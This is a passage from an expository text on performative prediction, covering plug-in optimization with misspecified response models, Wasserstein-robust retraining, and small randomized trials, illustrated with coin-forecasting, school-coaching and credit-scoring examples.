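A decision-dependent set can therefore cover responses that a fixed set misses, but it must be built around a response map or causal graph that may itself be wrong. The earlier problem of choosing a set remains, and it is harder here because observing more of the same behaviour cannot show which set is right.

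### Learning the response by trial

The direct way to learn how people respond to decisions is to try different ones. In *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, Lin and Zrnic (2024) deploy randomly chosen decisions, fit a model of the response to the results, and then optimize as if the fitted model were right. They do not assume that the model has the correct form.

In one of their examples, a forecaster predicts the chance $\theta$ that a coin lands heads, and a higher $\theta$ makes heads more likely. Suppose the true chance is $0.5+0.2\theta+0.1\theta^2$, but the forecaster fits a straight line, $0.5+\beta\theta$. With many trials at values of $\theta$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fitted $\beta$ approaches 0.275. The table compares this with other approaches.

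| Approach | Prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the response | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Retrain until stable | 0.68 | 0.216 |
| Fit the line, then optimize | 0.81 | 0.205 |
| Best possible | 1.00 | 0.200 |

The wrong model removes most of the avoidable error. The example also shows that predictive accuracy is a proxy, because the best forecaster pushes the coin towards heads to make it easier to predict. A school that optimized its forecasts for accuracy could likewise improve them by making pupils' results more predictable, whether or not the pupils learned more.

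In general, Lin and Zrnic prove that the loss exceeds the best possible by at most

$$2\times(\text{error from the model's form}+\text{error from limited data})$$

The first error remains however many trials there are, while the second typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of trials $n$. Methods that assume no model of the response avoid the first error, but their remaining error shrinks slowly. For one cited method, it shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for a decision with $d$ parameters. With nine parameters, halving that error takes about a thousand times as many trials, while halving the fitted model's second error takes four times as many.

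Repeated retraining does not require knowing in advance how people will respond to a decision. In *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026) collect new data after each deployment and retrain against the worst distribution within a Wasserstein ball around that data. They prove that this process converges to a stable decision if people respond weakly enough and the loss is sufficiently smooth and curved. In their credit-scoring simulations, ordinary training gave the most accurate classifier when applicants did not respond, but robust training did better at every nonzero level of response they tested.

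A lender eventually sees who defaults, but a school that records only test scores after coaching doesn't see how much its pupils have learned. If it builds an ambiguity ball around the new, higher scores, it won't detect that they have stopped tracking learning. It has to measure learning separately, with an assessment for which nobody has coached the pupils.

A trial of this kind can be small. Suppose the school coaches 200 pupils chosen at random and compares their learning with that of 200 others. If coaching raises scores by one point, the trial estimates $b$ to within about 0.2 at 95% confidence. An estimate of 0.1 would replace the range from 0 to 0.8 with one from −0.1 to 0.3, which also allows for coaching doing harm.

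The trial is informative only if people respond to it as they would to the real policy. Families may not buy books for a pilot that lasts one term, and answers may leak only once a test decides university places. A trial may also leave some responses untested. In another credit-scoring test by Xue and Sun, trial deployments showed how applicants respond to the classifier's weights on two of the nine features. The nominal map assumed no response on the other seven, while the true strength of the response ranged from −1 to 1. A robust classifier had a lower error rate than the ordinary one throughout that range, although its average loss was higher when the assumption was correct. Trials and ambiguity sets can therefore be combined, with the set covering only the responses that the trials could not test.
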